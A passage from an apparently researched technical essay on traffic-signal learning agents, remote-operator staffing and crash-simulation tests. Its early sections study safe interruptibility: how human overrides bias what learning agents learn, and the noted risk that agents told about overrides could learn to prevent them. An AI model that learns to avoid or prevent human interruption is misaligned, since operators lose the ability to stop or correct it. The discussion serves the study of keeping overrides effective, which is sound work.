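$$P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t,\theta\big)=P\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1}\mid Q^{(1)}_t,\dots,Q^{(m)}_t,s_t,a_t\big).$$

Here $m$ is the number of agents and $Q^{(i)}_t$ is agent $i$'s table of estimates at time $t$.

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the exploration condition holds if, for instance, each agent acts at random with probability $c/\log t$ and obeys interruptions with probability $1-c'/\log t$, for constants $c$ and $c'$ between 0 and 1. These rates change very slowly. With both constants at 1 and a choice every 5 seconds, each agent would still act at random 7% of the time and ignore 7% of interruptions after a million steps, or 58 days, which no road authority would accept. But the rates are meant for the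 case where an operator tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and they expect rates that change faster to work in practice.

The independence condition is easiest to meet for joint action learners, which observe what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. At junction B, such a learner would have one entry for "long green at B, normal signals at A" and another for "long green at B, red at A". An override changes how often each combination occurs, but has no effect on what follows from a given combination. The proof splits the probability of an update into two factors:

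$$P(Q_{t+1}=q\mid Q_t,s,a,\theta)=\sum_{r,s'}P\big(F(s,a,r,s',Q_t)=q\big)\,P(r,s'\mid s,a).$$

$F$ is the learning rule and $a$ is the joint action. If the rule doesn't use $\theta$, as in Q-learning, neither factor depends on $\theta$, so the condition holds.

Joint action learning solves the problem of learning the values, but B's agent must still choose a green before it observes what A does. If it assumes that A will choose its action from the best combination, it picks the long green and earns 2 whenever police hold A. Joint action learning is also impractical for a whole city, because there are far too many joint actions.

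Larger systems usually rely on independent learners, which keep estimates only for their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove with a small game that these fail the independence condition. Agents $a$ and $b$ each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Suppose $b$ currently prefers 1, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it explores by choosing at random. An interruption forces it to play 1. When $a$ plays 0, it earns the reward only if $b$ also plays 0, which has probability

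$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta_t).$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, agent $a$ is rewarded 10% of the times it plays 0 if nobody interrupts $b$, and 5% of the times if people interrupt $b$ at half of all steps. Interrupting $b$ therefore changes what $a$ learns about its own action, as in the junction example.

### Discarding the interrupted data

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a signal at the end of each step, before the agents update their estimates, that indicates whether anyone interrupted any agent. All the agents then discard the interrupted steps. In the researchers' model, an interruption depends on the current state and a random draw, and is independent of what happens next given the state and actions. In the remaining steps, every agent followed its own policy and the road responded as usual. The remaining data therefore have the same distribution as data from a system without interruptions,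 and independent learners satisfy both conditions.

In the junction example, discarding the data from police holds leaves an average of 10 for the long green and 8 for the short one, so B's agent goes back to the long green.

The proof assumes that agents observe the full state of the system, which would often be untrue in a real control room. Suppose an operator takes over a junction whenever her camera shows a blocked exit lane, which the agent's readings miss. If the exit is blocked in one of every ten situations that give the same readings, and a long green gives a reward of 10 when the exit is clear and 0 when it is blocked, the true average reward is 9. Discarding the overridden steps removes all the zeros, so the agent learns a value of 10 and has no data on blocked exits to draw on when the operator is busy elsewhere. Orseau and Armstrong had already warned that removing interrupted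 histories is likely to introduce bias.

The remedy also wastes data in a large network, because every agent discards a step when any one of them is interrupted. If people override each junction 1% of the time, independently of the others, the agents lose 26% of their data in a network of 30 junctions and 87% in a network of 200. A designer could discard data only from junctions near the interruption, but the proof doesn't cover that.

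Interruptions still make some states and actions more common than others, and El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this can influence which of several stable outcomes the agents reach. For example, frequent police holds on an east-west road might lead the agents to coordinate their green lights along the north-south roads.

The theorems also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action, whereas most modern traffic agents use neural networks, in which an update for one state changes the estimates for others. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave that case open but suggest training more often on data from periods when nobody has interrupted the agents for a long time.

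### Ignoring overrides and coping with them

B's agent discards the interrupted data, so it learns the right values for a road without police holds. But police still hold A 30% of the time, so the long green averages 7.6 on the actual road. The agent with no protection against interruptions earned 8. An agent that can detect when police hold A can use the long green at normal times and the short one during holds, for an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4.

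Dynamic safe interruptibility is meant to stop overrides from distorting what agents learn. Performing well during an override is a separate aim, and a system can achieve either without the other. Langlois and Everitt found a similar trade-off for single agents. Agents whose learning methods ignore changes to their actions do not learn to avoid damaging themselves, because damage also changes what their actions do.

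The average loss from not knowing about the holds depends on how common they are. If police hold A less than 25% of the time, B does better by always using the long green than by always using the short one. At 1%, always using the long green averages 9.92, against 9.98 for the agent that knows about the holds. The difference is small on average, but all of it falls during the holds, when B earns 2 instead of 8 and an ambulance may be trying to get through.

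The signal in El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy could help here too, even though it arrives only after each step. If B's agent makes a choice every five seconds, a ten-minute hold covers 120 choices. An agent that assumes a hold will continue until the signal stops makes only two wrong choices, one at the start and one at the end. It also doesn't need to discard anything, because it can learn separate values for normal operation and for holds.

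Some recent work has agents predict overrides. Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating the chance of a human override from a running average of past interventions. In *Flip-Team* (2026), a person and an agent plan their takeovers together to minimise a shared cost, and the person has the higher authority. Both models have a single agent with no neighbours. At junction B, a prediction would help much less than a notification. If the agent knew only that police hold A 30% of the time, its best choice would be the short green, with an average of 8.

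Agents that are told about overrides could get better at preventing them. This risk doesn't arise in the example, because B's choices have no effect on the police, but Bob's car did affect Adam's decision to brake. One partial safeguard is to train in a simulator where holds start and end on a schedule that the agents cannot influence. The agents can then learn what to do during a hold without ever being rewarded for preventing one.

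Orseau and Armstrong end their paper with the related case of an agent that is interrupted every night at 2 am or is told in advance about an interruption. The agent should prepare so that the interruption does little harm, and they suggest that this may require a completely different solution. In traffic, the equivalents are planned road closures and sports events.

### Agents that have stopped learning

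All the learning problems above disappear if the agents' policies are frozen before deployment, as they were on I-24. Orseau and Armstrong treat this as the easy case, since a designer can finish training the agent and then add the override. With a frozen policy, Bob's car could not learn to tailgate on the road, though it might already have learned to do so in training.

The coordination problem remains when agents are frozen. A frozen agent at B that learned the long green will keep using it while police hold A, and it will earn a reward of 2 every time. It also can't adapt if holds become more frequent. Freezing only postpones the learning problem if engineers later retrain the agents on road data without marking which steps included an override.

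Designs that give each agent its neighbours' latest policies, such as Chu and colleagues', have another weakness. While police control A, the input its neighbours receive would still describe the greens A's software would have chosen, unless someone replaces it with what A's signals are actually doing.

### Preparing the neighbours

In *Integrating Transit Signal Priority into Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning based Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Vishnoi and colleagues (2024) simulated bus priority at two junctions about 490 m apart, a setup similar to the two-junction example. They first trained a pair of agents for general traffic, then separate bus agents that take over when a bus approaches. In one version, only the junction that the bus was approaching switched to its bus agent. In the other, both switched when the bus neared the first junction.

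Bus travel time fell by 22% when the junctions switched separately and by 27% when they switched together. Kwesiga and colleagues list the second junction's extra time to adjust as one possible reason for the larger drop. But the bus agents that switched together had a different reward and trained more stably, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the difference came from advance notice. When the bus agents trained separately, bus delay kept fluctuating even after its average had levelled off, which the researchers attribute to each agent changing the other's environment.

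Emergency vehicles provide a more direct test of the neighbour's role. Signal pre-emption gives an ambulance a green light at each junction on its route. *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) assigns a special reward to the agent at the junction the ambulance is approaching, and another to the agent at the next junction, which learns to clear the road between the two junctions. The agents can infer these roles from their own and their neighbours' readings, which include the ambulance's distance and its next turn.

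The ambulance took 199 seconds to cross a simulated grid of 25 junctions. When the researchers gave the next junction an ordinary agent instead, the trip took 289 seconds, and the average travel time of all vehicles rose from 322 to 347 seconds. So most of the benefit to the ambulance can depend on a junction it has not reached yet. With conventional pre-emption and fixed signal timings, average travel time was 5 to 10% higher than with no ambulance. In a longer version of the paper, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2022) also warn that traffic away from the route is likely to suffer if adjacent junctions don't coordinate.

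EMVLight's agents keep control of every junction, including the one with the ambulance, and they know its route. A police officer directing traffic by hand, however, does not follow a policy that the neighbouring agents have trained with. EMVLight also needs a rule for when two emergency vehicles meet at one junction, and *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (2025) leaves open how to set rewards in that case.

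Another approach is to override agents on purpose during training. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, add a learner called the Switcher, which chooses when to override and which agent. The imposed action is either random or chosen to do as much harm as possible, and the other agents learn to respond. The Switcher receives a fixed penalty for each override, so it learns to override when doing so causes the most damage.

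In one test, four to six simulated cars had to cross junctions on a grid without colliding, while random or harmful overrides continued. Agents trained with the Switcher finished with 11% more reward than agents trained by the same algorithm without it, and they had fewer collisions. A rival method did about as well when the same agent failed every time, but worse when any agent could fail at any moment.

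Mguni and colleagues warn that if the Switcher's penalty for overrides is close to zero, it will use them everywhere and the other agents will become too cautious. Junction B's agent would become too cautious in the same way if it trained with A always on hold, because it would learn to use the short green even on a normal day. The faults in these tests also differ from a police hold, which lasts for minutes and serves a purpose, because the software decides again at each step whether to impose a fault. A designer preparing agents for police holds should therefore simulate long holds at realistic times and include a reading that shows the neighbours when one is in force.

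## Queueing models of how many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator can help only one stuck vehicle at a time, so when one team serves a thousand vehicles, a vehicle's chance of reaching someone depends on how many others need help at the same time. A vehicle that has to wait may block the road. Researchers now model fleets with formulas that telephone engineers developed a century ago to decide how many lines an exchange needed.

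### The load on a control room

The arrival rate, $\lambda$, is the number of requests per unit of time from the whole fleet. The handling time, $\tau$, is how long a person spends on one request on average, including the time to work out what is going on. Their product is the offered load,

$$A=\lambda\tau,$$

which is the average number of people who would be busy if someone were always free to answer. In an invented example, each of 1,000 vehicles asks for help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. The load is 1,000 × 30 / 3,600, or about 8.3.

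Nine people could therefore keep up on average, but requests bunch up by chance. The Erlang C formula, which Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies to remote operators, gives the probability that a request has to wait when $N$ people are on duty:

$$P_C(N,A)=\frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\,\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^i}{i!}+\frac{A^N}{N!}\,\frac{N}{N-A}}.$$

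Increasing the staff from nine to 12 reduces the share of requests that wait from 76% to 18%, and the average wait among those requests from 45 seconds to 8. Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity. A fleet ten times the size needs about 95 staff to keep the share at 18%, rather than ten times as many (120).

The formula assumes that any operator can take any request, that handling times follow an exponential distribution, and that requests form a Poisson process, meaning they arrive independently at a steady average rate. A request in one minute therefore does not change the chance of another in the next.

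The same arithmetic applies to a traffic management centre. Suppose two crashes an hour need an operator, and each takes 30 minutes of her time. The load is 1, so a single operator would keep falling further behind. With two operators, a third of crashes have to wait for one, and the average wait over all crashes is 10 minutes. In the earlier break-even example, adding a 10-minute wait would mean a crash had to last at least 20 minutes, rather than 10, to justify a handover.

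### When one hazard stops the whole fleet

If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across the city and each vehicle needs help after every 5 minutes of driving, the 1,000 vehicles will at first send 200 requests a minute. Twelve people taking 30 seconds per answer can handle 24 a minute. The load is 100, far above the number of staff, so Erlang C no longer applies, because under its assumptions the queue would grow forever.

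The queue does stop growing, because stuck vehicles stop asking. If $D$ vehicles are driving, they send $D/5$ requests a minute, and the system settles when this equals the 24 answers a minute:

$$\frac{D}{5}=24,\qquad D=120.$$

So about 120 vehicles are driving, 12 are getting an answer, and about 870 are waiting. Each vehicle waits about 36 minutes for an answer, then drives for 5 minutes before it needs another.

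The fleet gets into this state quickly. The number of vehicles still driving after $t$ minutes is roughly $120+880e^{-t/5}$, so more than half have stopped within the first 5 minutes. Recovery is slower. If the power comes back after half an hour and vehicles go back to requesting help once an hour, the staff need about 64 more minutes to clear the queue.

These requests are correlated, meaning that a common cause makes many vehicles request help at about the same time, as in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Learned fleets are especially exposed to this because vehicles that share one policy may all get stuck on the same thing, such as a junction where the traffic lights are out, which human drivers would each handle slightly differently. The vehicles may also share a map and a mobile network, and a stopped vehicle can trap others behind it, which then request help too. The example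 leaves out this correlation, so it is probably too optimistic.

A rule that gives people the final say has little effect on the 870 vehicles in the queue, because the software's defaults determine what they do until someone answers.

Goodall estimates that if all driving in the United States were automated, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support the whole country, assuming that each vehicle needed 5 minutes of help once per 397 hours of operation and that requests were independent. Goodall also considers an extreme case in which a government lockdown stops every automated vehicle in a city. About 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any given moment, and if they all needed a remote driver at once, the entire national workforce could serve only about one in eight of them.

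### Requests that arrive in batches

Requests that arrive in groups are much more likely to wait, even without a hazard that lasts for hours. If the ordinary 1,000 requests an hour arrive in 20 groups of 50, the load on the 12 staff is still 8.3, but at most 12 requests from each group can start immediately. At least 76% have to wait, compared with 18% when requests arrive independently.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) develops a staffing model for such batches, which in this case come instead from a proposed method called look-ahead assistance. When a vehicle approaches something confusing, software simulates many ways the next moments could unfold and sends each one to a different person. The vehicle then uses the answer for whichever future happens. One request creates a batch of $n$ tasks, and bigger batches should make the vehicle safer because they cover more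 unlikely futures. Several people can also get the same task, as a check on one another.

The effect of batches is easiest to see with unlimited staff. If batches of $n$ arrive at rate $\lambda$ and each task takes $1/\mu$ on average, the mean number of tasks in progress is $n\lambda/\mu$, the same as for single tasks arriving at rate $n\lambda$. The variance, however, is

$$\frac{n(n+1)\lambda}{2\mu}$$

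instead of $n\lambda/\mu$. For groups of 50, that makes the standard deviation about five times as large. A manager who counted only the total number of requests would get the average right and hire too few people.

For large batches, Daw and colleagues show that the queue behaves like a reservoir whose level jumps when a batch arrives and then falls. From this they calculate a ratio $c$ such that, for batches of size $n$, having $cn$ operators keeps the chance that all of them are busy below one in a thousand. The number of operators grows in proportion to the batch size, but more slowly than the number of requests. Los Angeles has about twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis (71.8 billion against 34.5 billion), yet $c$ is 21.5 for Los Angeles and 11.7 for Minneapolis. With batches of 100, Los Angeles would need 2,150 operators for its 7.8 million vehicles.

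They also compared remote staff with a safety driver in each car. In a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis, even batches of 500 required no more than one person per taxi, and larger fleets did better. These calculations assume that each task takes one minute and that requests from different vehicles arrive as a Poisson process. The reservoir theorem allows correlated arrivals, so it could be applied to a blackout, but someone would have to estimate how many vehicles the blackout would stop.

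### Vehicles that make room for each other

Some requests cannot wait at all. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied automated vehicles that join a highway from a ramp. A remote supervisor takes control only if a collision is physically possible within the next few seconds. To check this, the software works out the furthest that each vehicle could travel in time $t$ at its current speed $v$ and maximum acceleration $a$:

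$$d=vt+\tfrac12at^2.$$

A person has to supervise a merge if the merging vehicle and at least one vehicle on the highway could both reach the merge point within 5 seconds. A car at 25 m/s that can accelerate at 1 m/s² could cover 137.5 m in that time. On an empty highway, the vehicle merges without supervision.

If every supervisor is busy, the merge goes ahead unsupervised. The share of such cases with $k$ supervisors follows from the Erlang loss formula, which has no queue:

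$$P_k=\frac{A^k/k!}{\sum_{i=0}^{k}A^i/i!}.$$

The probability that no supervisor is free when a request arrives is very sensitive to the load. With 12 supervisors, it is 6.1% at a load of 8.3 and 0.09% at half that load. Preventing a moderate share of the requests can therefore help far more than adding a few staff.

Hickert and colleagues compared three types of automated vehicle on the highway. An unconnected vehicle sends no information to the merging vehicle, so the software has to allow for the whole area where the unconnected vehicle could be. A connected vehicle sends its planned path, which shrinks that area to roughly the vehicle's own length. A cooperative vehicle also changes its speed to leave a gap, which slows the human drivers behind it.

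In one calculation, there was a 10% chance that a human driver on a ring road would be close enough to a merging vehicle for the merge to need supervision. Five cooperative vehicles spread randomly around the ring reduced the chance to 7.8%, or to 5.6% when human drivers tended to bunch up behind them. Across a larger network in which 30% of vehicles were automated, a team of supervisors that covered just over 90% of risky merges without cooperation covered 99.9999% with it. An uncovered merge doesn't necessarily end in a crash, because the test for risk is deliberately cautious.

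These results come from equations that assume, for simplicity, that vehicles arrive at each ramp independently, the highway flows freely, and cooperative vehicles have enough time to make room. A crash just past the merge point would violate all three assumptions.

Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, replaced the ring road with a simulation of 1,097 merge points in three California counties. They reconstructed the traffic of Wednesday, 1 August 2018 from road sensor data and counted how many merges needed a supervisor each second. The table gives the peak number of supervisors needed in Los Angeles County that day.

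| Who gets a supervisor | 25% of vehicles automated | 50% automated | 75% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated vehicle, all the time | 5,067 | 10,181 | 15,329 |
| Every merge | 38 | 60 | 82 |
| Risky merges, unconnected vehicles | 32 | 48 | 67 |
| Risky merges, connected vehicles | 29 | 41 | 49 |
| Risky merges, cooperative vehicles | 25 | 36 | 38 |

Almost all of the headline reduction of more than 99% comes from the step between the first two rows, where people stop watching vehicles that are just driving along the highway. That step assumes the software can be trusted between merges, which the simulation doesn't test. Cooperation has a smaller effect, though it still cuts the number of supervisors by 43% when three quarters of vehicles are automated. But in San Bernardino County, with half of vehicles automated, cooperative vehicles needed more supervisors at the peak (33) than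 vehicles that were only connected (27).

Cooperation helped more with reliability. With team sizes held fixed, it reduced the share of unsupervised risky merges by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude, while average traffic speed fell by no more than about 3%. The reliability figures again come from the loss formula, which assumes independent arrivals. The peak head counts don't depend on that assumption, but they describe an ordinary weekday and include no time for breaks or for a supervisor to recover between merges.

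### Why published ratios differ so much

Proposals and studies range from one vehicle per person to thousands. Much of the disagreement is about how often vehicles need help. Daw and colleagues based their city estimates on Waymo's 2018 record, in which the automated system handed over control (a disengagement) once every 11,154 miles. At that rate, with one person handling each request, about 18 people would be busy during the peak hour in Los Angeles. But Hickert and colleagues cite a later figure for Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco of one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles. At one request every 5 miles, 40,000 people would be busy during the same hour.

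The two rates measure different events, since a remote intervention may be brief advice to a vehicle that never gives up control. Staffing depends on the frequency of requests, and disengagements recorded with a safety driver on board are a poor substitute for it. Goodall's figure of 397 hours also comes from disengagement reports, so his national estimate has the same weakness.

The number of vehicles one person can supervise also depends on whether the job is to watch them continuously or only to answer requests. In a 2025 experiment at Coventry University, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated vehicles and passed any that needed intervention to a separate operator. The researchers concluded that five vehicles per person was efficient without being overwhelming. In queueing terms, someone who watches five vehicles spends a fifth of her time on each, whether or not anything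 happens. An assistant who only answers requests spends no time on vehicles that don't need help, which is how Waymo can have about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote operation, criticises such plans as too optimistic, including commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles. It warns that divided attention makes operators less able to intervene in time.

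In remote driving, by contrast, the handling time is the whole trip. Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Human in the Loop Automation*, modelled a ride-hailing service with fewer remote drivers than vehicles. The time per job includes the drive to pick up the passenger, so it changes with the state of the system. They distinguish three regimes by the size of the vehicle fleet relative to the workload, so even a single kind of service has no one correct ratio of vehicles to drivers.

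Most of these models also assume a person deals with one vehicle at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, tested operators with several requests at once and gave them a second display to monitor another vehicle. Overlapping work like this could raise capacity if vehicles can be left alone for part of the time, but switching between them reduces the gain. DGITM's *Economic references for ARTS* (2025), written for France's transport ministry, found that the economics of automated services depend heavily on the assumed reliability of the software and the expected level of service, so a ratio of vehicles to operators is hard to interpret without them.

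### Ways to cope with a surge

Few companies would pay to keep enough staff in reserve for a surge. In the blackout example, about 91 people would be busy at any moment even if no vehicle had to wait, so a company with 12 on duty would need some 80 more within minutes. Sharing staff between regions is cheaper. In the California simulation, a single team for three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, especially at high levels of reliability. But sharing works only if the regions don't peak together, so other cities can help during a local power cut but not when a faulty software update or a network failure hits every city at once.

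Ranking requests by urgency makes better use of the existing staff. *FleetAgent* (2026) proposes software that scores how urgently each vehicle needs an operator and writes a short explanation of its situation, so that operators lose less time switching between vehicles. Ranking alone doesn't get more vehicles moving, because the team still answers 24 requests a minute and about 870 vehicles still wait. But it could matter a great deal which vehicles wait. If one request in ten is urgent, the surge begins with 20 urgent requests a minute, which the team can handle. The explanations might help with the other requests, but cutting the handling time from 30 seconds to 20 would only raise the number of vehicles driving from 120 to 180.

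All this assumes that urgency is easy to measure and doesn't change. A vehicle stopped in a quiet street becomes urgent when a fire engine turns into the street, and the longer vehicles wait in the queue, the more of them will become urgent.

Applying one answer to many vehicles is more promising for correlated requests, because the vehicles share the problem that causes the surge. For example, an operator might tell every vehicle near a junction where the signals are out to treat it as an all-way stop. If each answer released eight vehicles, the 12 staff could release 192 a minute, slightly more than the 182 that would request help if none were already waiting. The staffing models above don't include this option, and look-ahead assistance does the opposite by putting many people on one vehicle's problem. The two ideas could be combined by having several people check an answer before it goes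 to a hundred vehicles. This check would be needed because a mistake would reach all of them. Sharing an answer fails if the situations only look alike, for instance if one of the junctions has a tram line through it.

The remaining option is to let vehicles decide more for themselves. If they could settle nine out of ten requests alone, the blackout would initially produce 20 requests a minute, a load of 10, and the original 12 people could cope. Cooperative merging is an attractive way to do this because the vehicles make the situation easier instead of just taking a bigger risk. In general, though, the vehicles would be acting alone in the same conditions that had made them ask for help. A company that raises the threshold for asking only when the queue is long in effect gives the software priority whenever people are busy, and it should test the software for that case.

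A more modest form of independence is enough to prevent much of the harm. A vehicle that can pull over to the kerb before it asks for help still waits 36 minutes, but it no longer blocks the lane. If it can't pull over, people on the spot may be able to help faster than the control room. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that many incidents with failing automated vehicles needed first responders, either to get remote assistance or to disable the self-driving system by hand. The paper suggests that better remote assistance could ease this bottleneck, but that people also need ways to interact with the vehicles beyond remote control. A police officer who could move a vehicle herself would remove one request from the queue, although the police would also be busy during a citywide blackout.

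## Simulation tests in accidents, demand surges and sensor failures

People who argue for human intervention assume that learned controllers do badly in crashes, surges and equipment failures. Researchers can test this in a simulator by running the same crash many times under different controllers. Some learned controllers do perform far worse in these conditions, but others perform only slightly worse, and a simple rule that needs no training often outperforms them all.

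None of the main experiments includes a human operator or a signal plan that an engineer would choose for a particular crash. The nearest comparison is fixed-time control, which cycles through the signal phases on a schedule meant for an ordinary day. The experiments can therefore show how much an agent's performance degrades, but not that a person would do better.

### Practice at a single junction

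Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, tested a learned agent at one simulated four-way junction, using traffic volumes from a real junction between 7 and 11 am. The agent chose one of four signal phases every 10 seconds. They compared the agent with optimised fixed timings and with actuated control, which adjusts green times as detectors register vehicles. The table gives average travel times in seconds at the end of training.

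| Scenario | Fixed timings | Actuated | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary morning | 341 | 300 | 202 |
| Crowd arriving for an event | 380 | 304 | 238 |
| Crowd leaving an event | 414 | 319 | 306 |
| No traffic from one direction | 311 | 227 | 197 |
| Crash on one approach | 402 | 324 | 258 |

In each row, the agent had trained on the scenario it was tested on. An agent that had trained only on ordinary mornings did far worse in the crash, and in extreme cases travel times almost tripled. The fourth row represents a crash further up the road that stops all traffic from the east. This test is easy because the junction has fewer cars to handle.

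An agent that had trained for 40 episodes on ordinary mornings needed only a couple more to cope with the crowd leaving an event. But each episode is four hours of traffic, so two of them last longer than most crashes. This kind of retraining prepares an agent for the next event but is too slow to help people already in the queue.

In the sensor tests, a broken sensor reported a queue of zero, the same reading as for an empty lane. In two of the three tests, sensors failed at random and were out of action about a sixth of the time. To protect the agent, Rodrigues and Azevedo had it read only the longest queue among the lanes that share a phase, so a working sensor in one lane could make up for a broken one in another. They also used dropout, which switches off random parts of the neural network during training so that it learns not to depend on any single input. When long failures wiped out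 the reading for a whole phase, average travel time was 437 seconds without dropout and 281 seconds with it. Under actuated control with all sensors working, it was 300 seconds.

These agents were also trained with sensor failures, and an agent trained without them was very sensitive to such failures. *Improving the generalizability and robustness of large-scale traffic signal control* (2023) tested sensor failures and demand surges on larger networks. The 2019 experiment's crash results are harder to extend because it used a single junction, where a queue can't back up into the next junction and drivers can't take another route.

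### How T-REX simulates a crash

*Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) introduces T-REX, a simulator built to include both effects. It extends SUMO, an open-source program that simulates individual vehicles. T-REX creates a crash by placing special vehicles across one or more lanes at a random point on a road. Each simulated hour has two incidents, and in the city networks busier roads get more of them. Their durations follow a distribution based on real incidents, with a mean of about 34 minutes (assuming that its rate of 0.029 is per minute). Every road between two junctions is an exit from one of them, so these crashes include the blocked exit lane from the earlier example.

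Drivers react only once they know about the crash. They can learn of it from the radio, roadside signs, online sources or the delay itself, and the chance that a driver knows is

$$P_{\text{aware}}=1-\prod_i(1-P_i),$$

where $P_i$ is the chance of learning from source $i$. For radio, T-REX assumes that 70% of drivers listen, that a broadcast goes out every 5 minutes, and that a listener has a one in two chance of noticing each one. After three broadcasts, 0.7 × (1 − 0.5³), or 61% of drivers, have heard. A driver who knows then changes route with probability

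$$\kappa=\frac{1}{1+e^{-V}},\qquad V=2.5\,\Delta p+2.5\,\Delta w-5.$$

Here $\Delta p$ measures how much the sensible onward routes have changed, and $\Delta w$ is the relative saving in travel cost from switching. Fewer than 1% of drivers turn off if both are 0, and half do if both are 1.

Drivers who stay on the road slow down once the wreck is within their stopping distance, which at 50 km/h is 35 m travelled while reacting plus 29 m while braking. They change lanes early to avoid the wreck and pass it at 8 km/h.

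Nguyen and colleagues had no data on how drivers respond to incident information, so they assumed or inferred those responses. In T-REX, signs on 40% of roads always start to show the crash after 10 minutes. A human operator who posted the warning after 3 minutes would change the traffic without adjusting any signals, but the simulations leave out this form of human control.

They compared four learned methods:

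- IDQN (independent deep Q-network) gives each junction its own agent, which reads its own lanes in detail and shares nothing with the others.
- IPPO (independent proximal policy optimization) is equally independent but adjusts its policy directly instead of estimating the value of each phase.
- MPLight works with pressure, the queue on the way into a junction minus the queue on the way out. All its agents share one neural network.
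- FMA2C (feudal multi-agent actor-critic) is hierarchical. A manager agent for each region watches traffic cross the region's borders and sets goals for the junction agents, which also receive their neighbours' readings and policies.

Four controllers that do not learn served as baselines. One used fixed timings and another picked phases at random. The third, max-pressure control, gave green to the phase with the highest pressure, and the fourth, greedy control, gave it to the phase with the most approaching vehicles.

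### What the crashes did to travel times

The table shows average travel times in seconds, first without incidents and then with them. The figures for the learned methods come from their best stretch of training, which makes them look better. The table omits the random controller and a fifth network, the seven-junction Ingolstadt corridor, where the paper's row labels conflict with its text.

| Controller | Grid, 16 junctions | Cologne corridor, 3 | Cologne region, 8 | Ingolstadt region, 21 |
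|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 205 → 214 | 76 → 117 | 115 → 129 | 295 → 309 |
| Max-pressure | 160 → 182 | 129 → 190 | 92 → 108 | 551 → 551 |
| Greedy | 145 → 161 | 135 → 158 | 85 → 93 | 302 → 334 |
| IDQN | 146 → 192 | 92 → 150 | 86 → 102 | 243 → 263 |
| IPPO | 224 → 271 | 115 → 190 | 111 → 178 | 310 → 337 |
| MPLight | 160 → 187 | 111 → 179 | 99 → 107 | 285 → 307 |
| FMA2C | 216 → 234 | 88 → 127 | 98 → 109 | 253 → 282 |

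With incidents, a non-learning controller was fastest in three of the four networks. In each of those networks, the same controller was also fastest in normal traffic, though sometimes only narrowly. On the grid, IDQN was less than half a second slower than greedy control without incidents and 31 seconds slower with them. In the large Ingolstadt network, IDQN was fastest both with and without incidents.

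Nguyen and colleagues also tested frozen agents in incidents. They left out IPPO because it had overfitted in training. Each pair of numbers in the next table shows the travel time for agents trained on normal traffic, then for agents trained with incidents.

| Network | Max-pressure | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 194 | 235 / 239 | 192 / 179 | 269 / 252 |
| Cologne corridor | 266 | 215 / 260 | 218 / 248 | 248 / 198 |
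| Cologne region | 133 | 153 / 146 | 129 / 224 | 292 / 224 |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 137 | 185 / 174 | 153 / 174 | 189 / 209 |
| Ingolstadt region | 597 | 285 / 453 | 515 / 556 | 366 / 334 |

Agents trained without crashes outperformed max-pressure control in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Three of those wins were in the Ingolstadt region, where max-pressure performs poorly even without crashes.

Training on incidents helped in only 7 of the 15 pairs. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that agents trained on normal traffic generalise better, but an 8 to 7 split is close to what chance would produce, and the standard deviation of travel times between runs was often more than 80 seconds. The result is still surprising, because training on incidents was decisive in Rodrigues and Azevedo's 2019 study. I think the most likely reason for the difference is that they tested their agent on the same crash it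 had trained on, while T-REX changes the crash's location and severity every time.

 Real crashes are more like the ones in T-REX.

### Why hierarchical coordination held up better

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much incidents disrupt learning itself. They added up travel time over the whole of training, with and without incidents, and took the relative difference:

$$\text{RAUC}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{incidents}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{normal}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{normal}}}.$$

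On the grid, this was 11% for FMA2C, 18% for MPLight, 24% for IDQN and 86% for IPPO. FMA2C had a lower figure than IDQN in all five networks, but in the Ingolstadt region MPLight and IPPO were lower still, with negative values. MPLight's result there isn't evidence of robustness, because it had failed to settle on a good policy even in normal traffic.

In a further experiment, agents first trained without incidents, then kept learning after crashes were introduced. On the grid, IDQN's travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400, while MPLight's rose by about 60 seconds and FMA2C's by about 25. IDQN then recovered slowly and erratically, while MPLight and FMA2C got worse as training continued. In the Ingolstadt region, FMA2C kept improving after the crashes began and settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 under greedy control.

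Nguyen and colleagues base their explanation on what each agent observes. An IDQN agent relies on detailed data about its own lanes, and after a crash those data form patterns it has not encountered before. It also cannot detect that the unfamiliar traffic comes from a blocked road two junctions away. FMA2C's manager observes the change in flow across the region and can set new goals for all the junctions in it, so they don't each have to work out a response alone.

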